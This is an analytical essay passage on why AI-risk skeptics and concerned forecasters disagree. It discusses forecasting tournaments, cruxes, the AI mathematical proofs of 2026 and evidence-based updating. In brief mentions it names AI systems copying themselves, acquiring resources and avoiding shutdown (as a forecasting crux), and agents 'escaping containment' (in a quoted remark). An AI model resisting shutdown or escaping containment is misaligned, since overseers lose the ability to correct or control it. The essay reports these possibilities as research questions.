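
The skeptics hardly changed their forecasts, and their median and mean moved in opposite directions. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. But three of the six said they did so because, after the recent release of GPT-4, governments and the public were taking the risk more seriously than they had expected, which had nothing to do with the skeptics' arguments. Only one cited a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans arrived, which the two groups had been arguing about.

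Rosenberg and colleagues used the project to test four explanations for the disagreement. They found moderate evidence against the one Alexander had suggested, that people hadn't engaged enough or didn't understand each other. Both groups could summarise the opposing arguments well but still disagreed.

Experts in other fields have also resisted changing their minds. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations, and only about 34% reported that anyone's beliefs had shifted. Another 24% reported no shift, and the rest said the question was too complicated for a yes or no. Some of these scholars had run joint studies that showed when each side's theory worked. The AI participants had no such study to run, so they could only exchange arguments and forecasts.

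### How much the best cruxes explained

Another explanation was that the two groups expected different things to happen by 2030. If so, they should have been able to find a crux, a question whose answer would bring their views closer together. They and the researchers came up with about 250 ideas for such questions, tested 33 with forecasts that took about ten minutes each, and studied four in more depth.

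One of the best questions was whether METR or a similar group would find, before 2030, that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The skeptics distrusted theoretical arguments but said they would respond to a demonstration, so a "yes" would worry them. The concerned group would worry less after a "no", because years of progress would have passed without these abilities appearing. Yet learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by roughly 5%.

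That figure weights each possible answer by how likely people thought it was, so an alarming but improbable result adds little to it, even if it would change many minds. Rosenberg and colleagues call such results "red flags" and were deliberately not looking for them. So they found that nobody could name a question for 2030 that was *likely* to close much of the gap, though some event before then could still close a lot of it.

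The groups' behaviour supports this reading. The gap between their medians shrank by about a fifth during the eight weeks, about four times the relative reduction expected from the best crux by 2030. Much of that seems to have come from outside news about how people were responding to AI, which gave the skeptics no reason to think the technology more dangerous.

The two groups also needed different evidence. The concerned participants' best cruxes were mostly about alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, while the skeptics' were about lethal technologies and AI systems that seek power in harmful ways. Near-term economic effects and progress in many AI abilities, though often debated in public, were weak cruxes for both. For each group, one of the most informative cruxes was whether their own peers had changed their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this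 is probably because people would take a trusted colleague's change of mind as a sign of surprising new evidence. But a group's views could also stay the same for a long time if everyone in it is waiting for someone else to change their mind first.

METR and the institute later studied a question closer to the main causal dispute. In a pilot survey, METR (2025) asked eight specialists in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters how much AI progress would accelerate, and how this would affect society, if certain hypothetical results came in. METR ran the survey because people still disagreed about what measurements of AI's research abilities implied. This kind of survey records what people think a result should imply before they know whether they'll like the result, though it can't settle the disagreement.

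### Agreement about AI, disagreement about what follows

The remaining two explanations did better. One was that the groups expected different things in the long run. Both thought AI would probably outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among the skeptics and 88% among the concerned group. But the concerned group's median estimate of when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the skeptics' was 2450.

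These answers count against the view that the dispute is about how capable AI will become. The skeptics accepted that AI would probably surpass people at nearly all valuable mental work within the century, yet they expected people to remain in charge for centuries more. Some thought AI would also need strong physical abilities to do severe harm, or that a long tail of tasks would still require humans. The 2450 figure deserves little weight in itself because the question was ambiguous. For instance, it didn't make clear whether people who always follow good advice from an AI system still count as the main force.

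The two groups nearly agreed about the risk over the next thousand years. The skeptics saw a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause human extinction, halve the population or make human life much worse. The concerned group placed most of that probability before 2100, while the skeptics spread theirs more evenly across the millennium.

The last explanation was that the groups had different worldviews. The skeptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the extinctions of large mammals that followed humans' arrival on most continents, and gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps. This is some of the best evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that worldviews are colliding, because the participants had spent weeks clearing up simple misunderstandings. But the researchers chose participants who strongly disagreed,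 so the study probably exaggerates how divided most experts are.

Truong and colleagues note that this months-long effort and their own study of podcasts both suggested that experts disagree more about causes and forecasts than about morals. The institute's 2025 article in the journal Risk Analysis is subtitled "Exploring the limits of adversarial collaboration", which sounds less hopeful than the "potential and pitfalls" in the original report's subtitle.

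### How the tournament's forecasts turned out

In September 2025 the institute scored the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Both groups had badly underestimated AI. The table shows the probabilities they had given to the actual outcomes.

| What happened | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| AI's score on MMLU, exam questions from many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
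| AI's score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Across all the questions, the experts and the superforecasters were about equally accurate, so the experts' better forecasts on AI don't show that they understood technology better. Both groups expected green technology to advance faster than it did, and the experts were further off. The experts expected direct air capture, which removes carbon dioxide from the air, to reach 0.60 million tonnes a year by 2024. The superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the true figure was 0.01 million. The experts seem to have expected more progress in general, which made their forecasts more accurate than the superforecasters' on AI but less accurate on carbon capture.

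Simply assuming that nothing would change, or that the current trend would continue, gave more accurate forecasts than the typical individual. These rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of many people's forecasts greatly improved accuracy, but it still didn't beat extending the trend.

Forecasters also sometimes overestimate AI. Epoch AI found that many people expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, to be near 90% by the end of 2025. The actual best score was closer to 80%. They had reasoned that scores usually climb quickly once they start rising, which is often true.

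The Forecasting Research Institute had hoped that short-term accuracy would show whose long-term forecasts to trust. It found almost no correlation between how accurate people had been so far and how high they thought the risk of extinction was. With only 38 questions, few of them about AI, the study could have missed a modest link. More questions can be scored in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will have said that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and experts 9%.

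### Whether surprise moved long-range views

The best evidence on whether forecasters respond to surprises comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. In the summer of 2025, and again in April and May 2026, the institute asked panel members how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. The scale puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10.

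Among people who answered both times, the experts' average forecast rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The gap between the groups fell by about half in nine months, although no one had organised a debate. The most common view among superforecasters in 2025 was that AI would matter about as much as credit cards, but by 2026 it was that AI would matter about as much as electricity.

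So long-range views do change, and superforecasters, who had underestimated AI more than experts in the 2022 tournament, changed theirs more. But the panel isn't the same group as the tournament's participants, and the change was gradual. About 74% of participants stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, and 11% lowered theirs by more than one level. Experts still gave level 10 only an 11% chance.

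The panel's short-term forecasts began to look cautious before the survey closed. When it opened on 20 April, the best AI systems could complete software tasks that take a person 1.5 hours, with 80% reliability. Experts expected that to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos.

### A workshop that found too little to argue about

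In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, hosted a two-day workshop for people from both main camps, including Kapoor, Thomas Larsen of the *AI 2027* team and the AI researcher Nicholas Carlini. The participants looked for near-term predictions on which they strongly disagreed and, to their surprise, found none. Carlini then brought in Narayanan, Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland and drafted the joint statement that Asterisk published in November.

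The failure to find disagreement made the dispute harder to settle. If both camps expect roughly the same things over the next few years, events in those years can't show which camp is right, unless both turn out to be wrong. A year later, some of what they agreed on already looks doubtful.

| What both camps expected | Late 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI might match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028 | Deadline still ahead |
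| Strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029 | Lifland and Kokotajlo now think it could well arrive before 2028 |
| In early 2029 people will still do most jobs | True so far |
| In early 2029 AI will be unable to discover new science independently | Already wrong for mathematics, on the most natural reading |
| At the end of 2029 AI might still fail to book a flight reliably | Deadline still ahead |

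The *AI 2027* team gradually moved away from the agreement. According to the statement, they had accepted the line about 2029 "only barely". In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) brought forward the forecasts for an "automated coder", an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using it. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 because coding agents had improved faster than expected. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) shortened the forecasts only slightly. The large change came in November, when Lifland and colleagues responded to METR's estimate of acceleration at Anthropic rather than to the year's famous proofs.

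### The proofs of 2026

Those proofs are nevertheless the clearest case of AI doing something both camps had thought was years away. On 8 September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations that describe flowing fluids. It is one of seven Millennium Prize problems, each worth $1 million. On 6 October the company released more than seven hundred mathematical papers (Lin, 2026, *Intelligence as Infrastructure*). They included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems no fast method can give even a slightly better approximation than those already known.

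In August, Howlett wrote in Scientific American (*No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem*) that Anthropic's model Claude couldn't prove the Riemann hypothesis, a claim from 1859 about how prime numbers are spread out. This remained correct for about a hundred days, until Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof on 20 November.

Whether this refutes the joint statement depends on the meaning of "independently" and "new science", which the statement doesn't define. A researcher has to choose a problem, find an approach, carry it out and check the result. The 2026 proofs differ in how much of this work AI did.

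The October papers come closest to independent work. In *New Math from OpenAI*, Mowshowitz reported that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. People chose the problems but didn't guide the model to the answers. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson quoted Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for years, as saying that the proof uses a completely new construction. Such a construction is hard to describe as recombining what people already knew.

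The Riemann proof was a collaboration between Alpöge and Claude. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and that Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Dupré, 2026) quotes Alpöge as saying he found the proof "working with Claude".

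Navier–Stokes is harder to classify. *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) notes that hours before OpenAI's announcement, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had posted about progress he and Alpöge had made on the same problem, building on a programme begun by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Buckmaster also described his dealings with OpenAI, and a dispute about credit followed. Outsiders can judge how independent such a result is only if they can see which ideas were available to the model when it started.

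AI has so far rarely chosen its own problems. A partial exception came in August, when Claude found a new result about the zeta function, which is central to the Riemann hypothesis. Anthropic describes the result as an unintended by-product of a broader request. Two of the company's mathematicians then examined the work to understand what was new. According to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026), people still set the agenda, supply the initial strategies and have to make sense of the results.

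If independence includes choosing the problem, AI hasn't clearly achieved it. But few people would hold a human to that standard. A doctoral student who solves a famous problem that a supervisor suggested has still made an independent discovery, and by the same standard, so has the model that proved the Unique Games Conjecture.

The word "science" in the prediction is more open to interpretation. A mathematician can check a proof by computer without building anything, whereas a biologist has to wait for cells to grow. Lin, a mathematician, writes that superintelligence now looks closer than ever to people in the field, but that many experimental scientists feel very differently. If "new science" means finding out how the physical world works, the prediction could still come true in 2029.

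Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, argues instead that the product of mathematics is human understanding, and that theorems and proofs are only byproducts. Alpöge released the Riemann proof as roughly 17 million lines of code with no paper to explain it, so by this standard much of the work remains. Collas is right about what mathematicians value, but it would be odd to use his standard to defend a forecast that had otherwise failed. Aspirin was a discovery even though doctors prescribed it for about seventy years before anyone understood how it worked.

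### What the proofs mean for the two camps

Both camps signed the prediction, so its failure in mathematics reflects badly on both, but it matters more as evidence against an assumption behind the prediction. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted the prediction because they didn't expect strong AGI soon. They seem to have assumed that AI would start making original discoveries at about the same time as it learned to do everything else people can do. Instead, AI produced famous proofs while people still did nearly all the jobs. That fits their view that impressive abilities needn't change society quickly, but it fits less well with the hope that a shortage of original ideas will slow AI research down.

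In his July keynote, which came before all these results, Narayanan predicted that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. The 2026 results in mathematics are consistent with that prediction. In an undated note about an Anthropic chart on the automation of its work, he explains why he expects no sudden break even if AI can do every task in most office jobs. He expects people to hand AI anything they understand well enough to specify, and to do the essential work between tasks themselves because it is hard to write down.

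Mathematics partly supports this argument, since people still chose the problems and have to make sense of the answers. But a single prompt was often enough for the October papers, so there can be very little work between tasks when the goal is clear. AI research has some clear goals, such as making a training run cheaper, and some unclear ones, such as deciding what to build next.

The same note warns that individual researchers can become more productive while science as a whole slows down, because people can see output at once but recognise progress only in retrospect. This is a reasonable worry about hundreds of new papers, but it doesn't apply to the Riemann hypothesis, because mathematicians had agreed it was important for well over a century before anyone proved it.

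### Who changed their minds

Dwarkesh Patel, who changed his mind in November, is the best-documented case of someone revising a long-range view because of these results. He had been cautious because human workers pick up small improvements as they go, and he saw no "easy way to slot this key capability into these models", as a Vox column quoted him. The column presented him and François Chollet as two very well-informed people who had reached contradictory conclusions.

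In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published on 13 November, Patel expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years. A major reason was the speed of progress in mathematics. The Riemann proof came a week later, so he was responding to the earlier results.

Mathematics barely tests Patel's old objection. A model can prove a theorem without learning on the job, because the problem doesn't change. The proofs are relevant only if AI research is enough like mathematics that AI will get very good at it too, and may then find a way to make models learn from experience. Someone who thinks AI research is more like running a company can accept every proof without changing their forecast.

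Ege Erdil is close to that position. His median forecast for full automation was still 2040 a week after the Riemann announcement. Williams, who also writes as a sceptic, moved partway towards the superintelligence camp. He concedes that its members have the better forecasting record on AI's abilities and are right about the direction of change, but he still doubts them on speed and scale.

Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, is less patient with people who don't change their minds. He recalls that twenty years ago even his most skeptical colleagues would have said the time to panic was when AI agents escaped containment and solved Millennium Prize problems. Now that such things have happened, he complains, some of the same people deny ever doubting that they would and name a new test, which he calls a "neverending shell game".

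The complaint is fair when someone promised to reconsider and didn't. But people can also learn that a test was bad. Many people once thought a machine would need general intelligence to win at chess. When a computer beat the world champion in 1997, the sensible conclusion was that chess didn't require it. Rejecting a test is reasonable if the person can explain why it failed and what a better one would be. A skeptic might now say that mathematics is a special case because computers can check proofs. This offers an explanation, and the skeptic should then expect AI to remain much weaker where checking is slow.

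Patel's new forecast can be checked at the end of 2028, sooner than most. If AI hasn't matched the best AI researchers by then, the most likely explanation will be the one he used to give, that research involves learning things no single problem can teach.

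## How far evidence can settle the dispute

People will be able to check Patel's forecast at the end of 2028, but the result may not bring the two sides much closer to agreement. People can accept the same evidence, reason about it correctly and still reach very different conclusions.

### Why shared evidence can leave people apart

Suppose Ana thinks there is an 80% chance that AI will rapidly transform the world, and Ben thinks there is a 2% chance. Ana's odds in favour are 4 to 1, and Ben's are 1 to 49. They then see evidence that is three times as likely if a rapid transformation is coming as if it isn't, so each should multiply their odds by three. Ana's odds become 12 to 1, or about 92%, and Ben's become 3 to 49, or about 6%.

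To reach 50%, Ben would need evidence that is 49 times more likely if the transformation is coming than if it isn't. Four independent pieces of evidence like the one above would have a combined factor of 81 (3 × 3 × 3 × 3) and take Ben to about 62%. But independent evidence is hard to find. If one new model sets four benchmark records, the same improvements probably explain all four, so their combined factor is much less than 81.

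Some evidence shouldn't change either of their minds, because it is equally likely whether or not a rapid transformation is coming. For example, both teams said in their joint essay in Asterisk that AI might soon beat experts on most existing benchmarks, so neither team will have much reason to change its mind if that happens. Ben might still change his if he chose 2% because he believes AI progress is about to stall.

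### How a theory can survive a failed prediction

Ana and Ben may also disagree about what a result shows. The physicist Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that scientists can never test a hypothesis by itself. To get a prediction from it, they also have to assume, for example, that their instruments work and that nothing has disturbed the experiment. If the prediction fails, they know only that the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is wrong. In 1951 the philosopher W. V. Quine extended the point to everything we believe, and argued that we can keep any belief if we change enough others. Philosophers call this problem underdetermination.

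Astronomers have twice had to decide whether an unexpected orbit meant that Newton's theory of gravity was wrong or that there was a planet they hadn't seen. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, they kept the theory and supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus. They found that planet, Neptune, in 1846. Mercury also strayed from its predicted path, and some astronomers proposed another hidden planet, Vulcan, but it didn't exist. The error was in Newton's theory, and Einstein's replacement explained Mercury's orbit in 1915.

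A July 2026 test of whether AI agents can do AI research leaves similar room for argument. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents research questions from two papers that weren't yet public. The agents used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days to write a paper on each question. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission. The agents did nearly all the engineering by themselves, including hundreds of experiments, but the graders rejected both of the agents' papers. One agent had planned to spend 42 hours exploring ideas but settled on one after five hours.

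Someone who expects AI to take over AI research soon can explain this result in several ways. A bug in the software that ran the agents forced one of them to restart its session 14 times. The graders knew that AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Opus 4.8 wasn't Anthropic's strongest model, but the company had deliberately limited what the stronger Fable 5 could do in frontier AI research. Kirgis and colleagues concede that AI companies may be able to speed up research a lot without agents that can handle such open-ended questions.

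Skeptics would have had excuses too if the papers had been good. Two papers are a tiny sample, people had chosen the questions, and conference reviewing is unreliable. When NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees judge the same papers, the results implied that a new committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

The best reply to Duhem and Quine is that a failure can still count as evidence when such an excuse is available. Suppose bad software had a 50% chance of ruining the agents' papers even if the model was good enough. The failure would still be twice as likely if the model wasn't good enough, so it remains evidence against the model, though weaker. A good excuse also leads to new predictions, as the hidden planet did for Uranus. Kirgis and colleagues tested the software excuse by repeating one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own software,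 and saw many of the same failures. They can test the excuse about weak models in the same way, because researchers keep writing new papers. Anyone who blames the model each time should become less confident in that explanation if several stronger models fail too.

Bias can still affect how people interpret the results. Narayanan and Kapoor helped to design the study, and the team acknowledges that some of its members are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. The coauthors couldn't agree whether the agents lacked creativity, lacked judgement or got stuck on an early idea. The explanation matters for forecasts, since developers may find it much easier to stop an agent getting stuck than to give it good judgement.

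### Whether anyone can predict future knowledge

In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), the philosopher Karl Popper argued that nobody can scientifically predict the future course of history. He reasoned that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history, and that nobody can scientifically predict what people will come to know, because anyone who could work out tomorrow's discovery today would already have made it. This objection to long-range forecasts doesn't depend on how people interpret evidence. Popper thought the same limit applied to machines, so a very capable AI system couldn't predict its own future discoveries either.

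Narayanan and Kapoor similarly say that people at the start of the Industrial Revolution couldn't have foreseen electricity. If Popper is right, a detailed scenario such as *AI 2027* can't be a scientific prediction, because it depends on research methods that nobody has invented yet.

But people can sometimes predict that a problem will be solved without knowing the solution. In May 1961 President Kennedy set the goal of landing a man on the Moon by the end of the decade. NASA didn't decide until 1962 to use a small separate craft for the landing, yet it met the deadline. Other programmes that began with confident forecasts have failed, including Japan's computer project of the 1980s. The record of such forecasts can therefore help to show how far to trust them.

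Popper allowed predictions that certain developments will follow under certain conditions. "If AI does nearly all AI research, progress will speed up sharply" is one such prediction. His argument also applies to skeptics, because anyone who is sure that AI will take decades to change the economy is predicting that nobody will discover a way around the bottlenecks.

People's reactions make detailed scenarios even less reliable. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that the expectation of powerful AI could cause upheaval before the technology arrives, for example if people organise against it. That is a good reason to distrust any single scenario, but listing more scenarios doesn't show which are likely.

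### When the evidence comes too late

Even decisive evidence is of little use if it arrives too late to act on. If a company automated its research in secret, outsiders would find out last, and both teams agree in Asterisk that rapid progress in secret would be dangerous. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) points out that institutions already take years to understand and respond to a new technology, and may not speed up when AI progress does.

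A rough calculation shows how little time there could be. In the August update by Lifland and colleagues, Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making programmers at the leading AI companies twice as fast. He thought that once the speed-up reached about 20 times, a company would rather fire its programmers than give up AI. He also estimated that the gain from AI, meaning the speed-up minus one, doubles every five months. Growing from 1 to 19 would take just over four doublings, or about 21 months. By comparison, the European Union's AI Act took more than three years from proposal to entry into force.

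Governments can save time by deciding in advance what they will do if a particular result appears. They can also take steps now that would help under either view, such as building the defences against misuse that Kapoor and Narayanan recommend. These defences may not be enough against a catastrophe that leaves no chance to try again.

### Changing one's mind in advance

People can also act before the evidence arrives, based on how they expect to react to it. In a 2023 essay, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued that someone who expects to be more worried about AI later should be more worried now.

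In one of his examples, someone thinks there is an 80% chance that a future model, which he called GPT-6, will be frighteningly capable. They would put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't. Their estimate today should be the weighted average, which is 42%. If they say 10% today, they are ignoring their own belief that the model will probably be frighteningly capable.

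Carlsmith made this mistake himself. He estimated a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070, and a 65% chance that people would build the relevant kind of AI by then. These figures implied only about an 8% chance of catastrophe if people did build it. He realised that he would be far more frightened than an 8% risk would warrant if he were facing such machines, and that his 5% was therefore too low.

The same reasoning limits how much anyone can expect to change their mind. A person can't consistently think there is more than a 50% chance that their estimate will ever double, or more than a 10% chance that it will ever grow tenfold. Ben's estimate is 2%, so he can give it at most a 4% chance of ever reaching 50%. If he thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will take over AI research, and that this would raise his estimate to 50%, his estimate should already be at least 5%. Ana's estimate is 80%,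 so she can give it at most a 25% chance of ever falling to 20%.

Some predictable changes in an estimate are still reasonable. Carlsmith describes someone in a boat who thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall ahead, and a 10% chance that any waterfall there is big enough to kill them. They put their chance of dying at 8% now, but that will probably rise to 10% when they pass the place where a sign would have said "No waterfall" if there weren't one. Likewise, someone who thinks AGI is likely but probably safe should expect to become slightly more worried as it gets closer, but shouldn't expect to jump from 8% to 50%.

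One objection is that our later reactions may be less accurate than our present ones. People who are afraid of flying will overestimate the danger once they are on the plane, so they shouldn't adopt that estimate beforehand. Carlsmith accepts this, but mostly trusts his future self, who will have seen more. That trust seems right when he is reacting to measured results, but less so with an impressive demonstration.

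When forecasters repeatedly change their estimates in the same direction, they may not be using everything they know. The superforecasters on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel raised their estimates of AI's importance between 2025 and 2026, which is reasonable if events surprised them. If they expect to raise them again next year, they should do it now. In 2025 the *AI 2027* team moved its dates later, and in 2026 it moved them earlier. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote in April, "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" Forecasts should move in both directions when people already use everything they know, though this doesn't show that the team's dates are right.

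### Observations that would separate the views

The most useful observations are those that one view makes likely and the other makes unlikely.

| Observation | Superintelligence view | Normal technology view | Late 2026 | When we could know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI does nearly all AI research, and progress speeds up sharply | Expected within years | Very unlikely, because limits outside AI systems remain | Not yet; Anthropic's progress is about twice its old rate | A year or two after AI takes over the research |
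| AI does nearly all AI research, but progress stays near today's pace | Unlikely | Likely, if AI takes over the research at all | Not yet | Several years after AI takes over the research |
| General assistants handle everyday tasks reliably without supervision | Plausible by about 2030, probable by about 2035 | Likely to take much longer | Agents finish some long tasks alone but often need help | By 2030, if it happens early |
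| AI clearly beats trained teams with simple tools at forecasting, or at persuading people to act against their own interests | Possible, since human ability is no ceiling | Not expected | The two sides have no agreed test | About a year after a fair forecasting test begins |
| Economic growth far above its historical rate | Expected soon after strong AGI | Not expected; gains build up over decades | US growth looks ordinary | Within a year or two of a jump |

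The most informative evidence would be what happens after AI takes over AI research. Suppose progress would then have a 70% chance of speeding up sharply if a rapid transformation is coming, and a 2% chance if it isn't. Leaving aside what Ana and Ben learn from the takeover itself, a sharp acceleration would move Ben from 2% to about 42% and Ana to over 99%. If progress didn't speed up, Ana would fall to about 55% and Ben to below 1%. Either result would shrink the gap between them from 78 points to less than 60. The figures are invented, but they show why this question could narrow the disagreement far more than the best cruxes from the 2023 collaboration.

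Reliable assistants would help settle the dispute mainly if they came early. Both teams accept that AI might still be unreliable at such tasks at the end of 2029, so failure until then would do little to settle it. *Hurtling through 2026* reports no known case of an AI planning a wedding from start to finish, and says that unreliability and poor judgement would make such a large project very hard.

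Forecasting is easier to test than persuasion, but it takes many questions to separate skill from luck. If an AI system made the better forecast 55% of the time, testers would need about 400 independent questions to be fairly sure that it was ahead. They would need many years to gather that many from elections alone, but could do it in one year with short-range questions about many countries. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted only that AI wouldn't "meaningfully" outperform trained people, so the two sides would first have to agree on how large a lead counts as meaningful. Persuasion is harder to test because researchers can't ethically talk people into seriously harming themselves. They have to run experiments with small stakes, and the results may not hold when the stakes are large.

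Economic growth is the slowest sign to read unless it changes enormously. Kapoor and Narayanan cite Derek Thompson's observation in May that US growth had so far been average. Both views predict ordinary growth before strong AGI, so this is weak evidence for either. If growth normally varies by about two percentage points from year to year, a jump from 2.4% to 10% would be obvious at once, but a rise from 2.5% to 3.5% would take about 16 years of data to detect with fair confidence.

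### What came of the plans to measure progress

Several groups have tried to build better indicators. In September 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that experts disagreed even about things they could observe, such as how fast AI was spreading. They argued that effort on prediction would be misdirected until people got much better at measuring the present. They planned to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which tested AI agents on benchmarks, into an early-warning system for agents becoming capable enough to transform a particular field.

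In 2026 they looked for early warnings through another project, CRUX, a collaboration of 17 researchers. *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, by Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, describes its first test, in which an AI agent built an iPhone app and published it in Apple's App Store. The agent made two errors, one of which needed a person to step in. The researchers told Apple a month before they published the result, because it suggested that AI could fill the store with spam. The experiment with the two research papers followed in July. Case studies like these are useful for showing how an agent fails, but they don't establish how much success would count as crossing a threshold.

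The plan for shared indicators has produced less. In November 2025 both teams wrote in Asterisk that they were still working together on metrics to distinguish between the two futures they predict. They don't appear to have published any since.

In August, Lifland and colleagues graded their own scenario, *AI 2027*, and found that events were moving at about 70–90% of the predicted speed, depending on which measures they included and how they combined them. This is impressive for such a detailed forecast, but success on measures where both views predict the same result doesn't favour either. The views do differ on how much AI will speed up AI research. That measure lagged well behind most of the others, partly because the team had lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping when the scenario began.

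Nobody outside the AI companies can measure well how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated a twofold speed-up, which lay between the 1.04 to 1.2 times found in a METR study and the average of four times in a survey of Anthropic's staff. If his other assumptions are kept, starting from 4 would bring the 20-fold speed-up in about September 2027, while starting from 1.04 would delay it until about April 2030. Better measurement of the current speed-up could therefore settle more than two years of disagreement about that date.

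The companies already have much of the necessary information. Chan and colleagues propose more than a dozen metrics, including how researchers divide their time and how much of the research budget goes to computing instead of staff. These metrics would be harder to exaggerate than employees' impressions of their own speed. Some are commercially sensitive, so Chan and colleagues suggest that companies could report them to governments in confidence, perhaps as totals for the whole industry.

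Researchers also need to repeat their tests on newer models. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes several tests of AI research that were run on models from 2024 and 2025, and reports finding no later results for any of them. One was PaperBench, in which agents try to reproduce published machine-learning papers from scratch. The best agent scored 21% in early 2025. Without scores for newer models, PaperBench can't show whether agents have since become much better at this.
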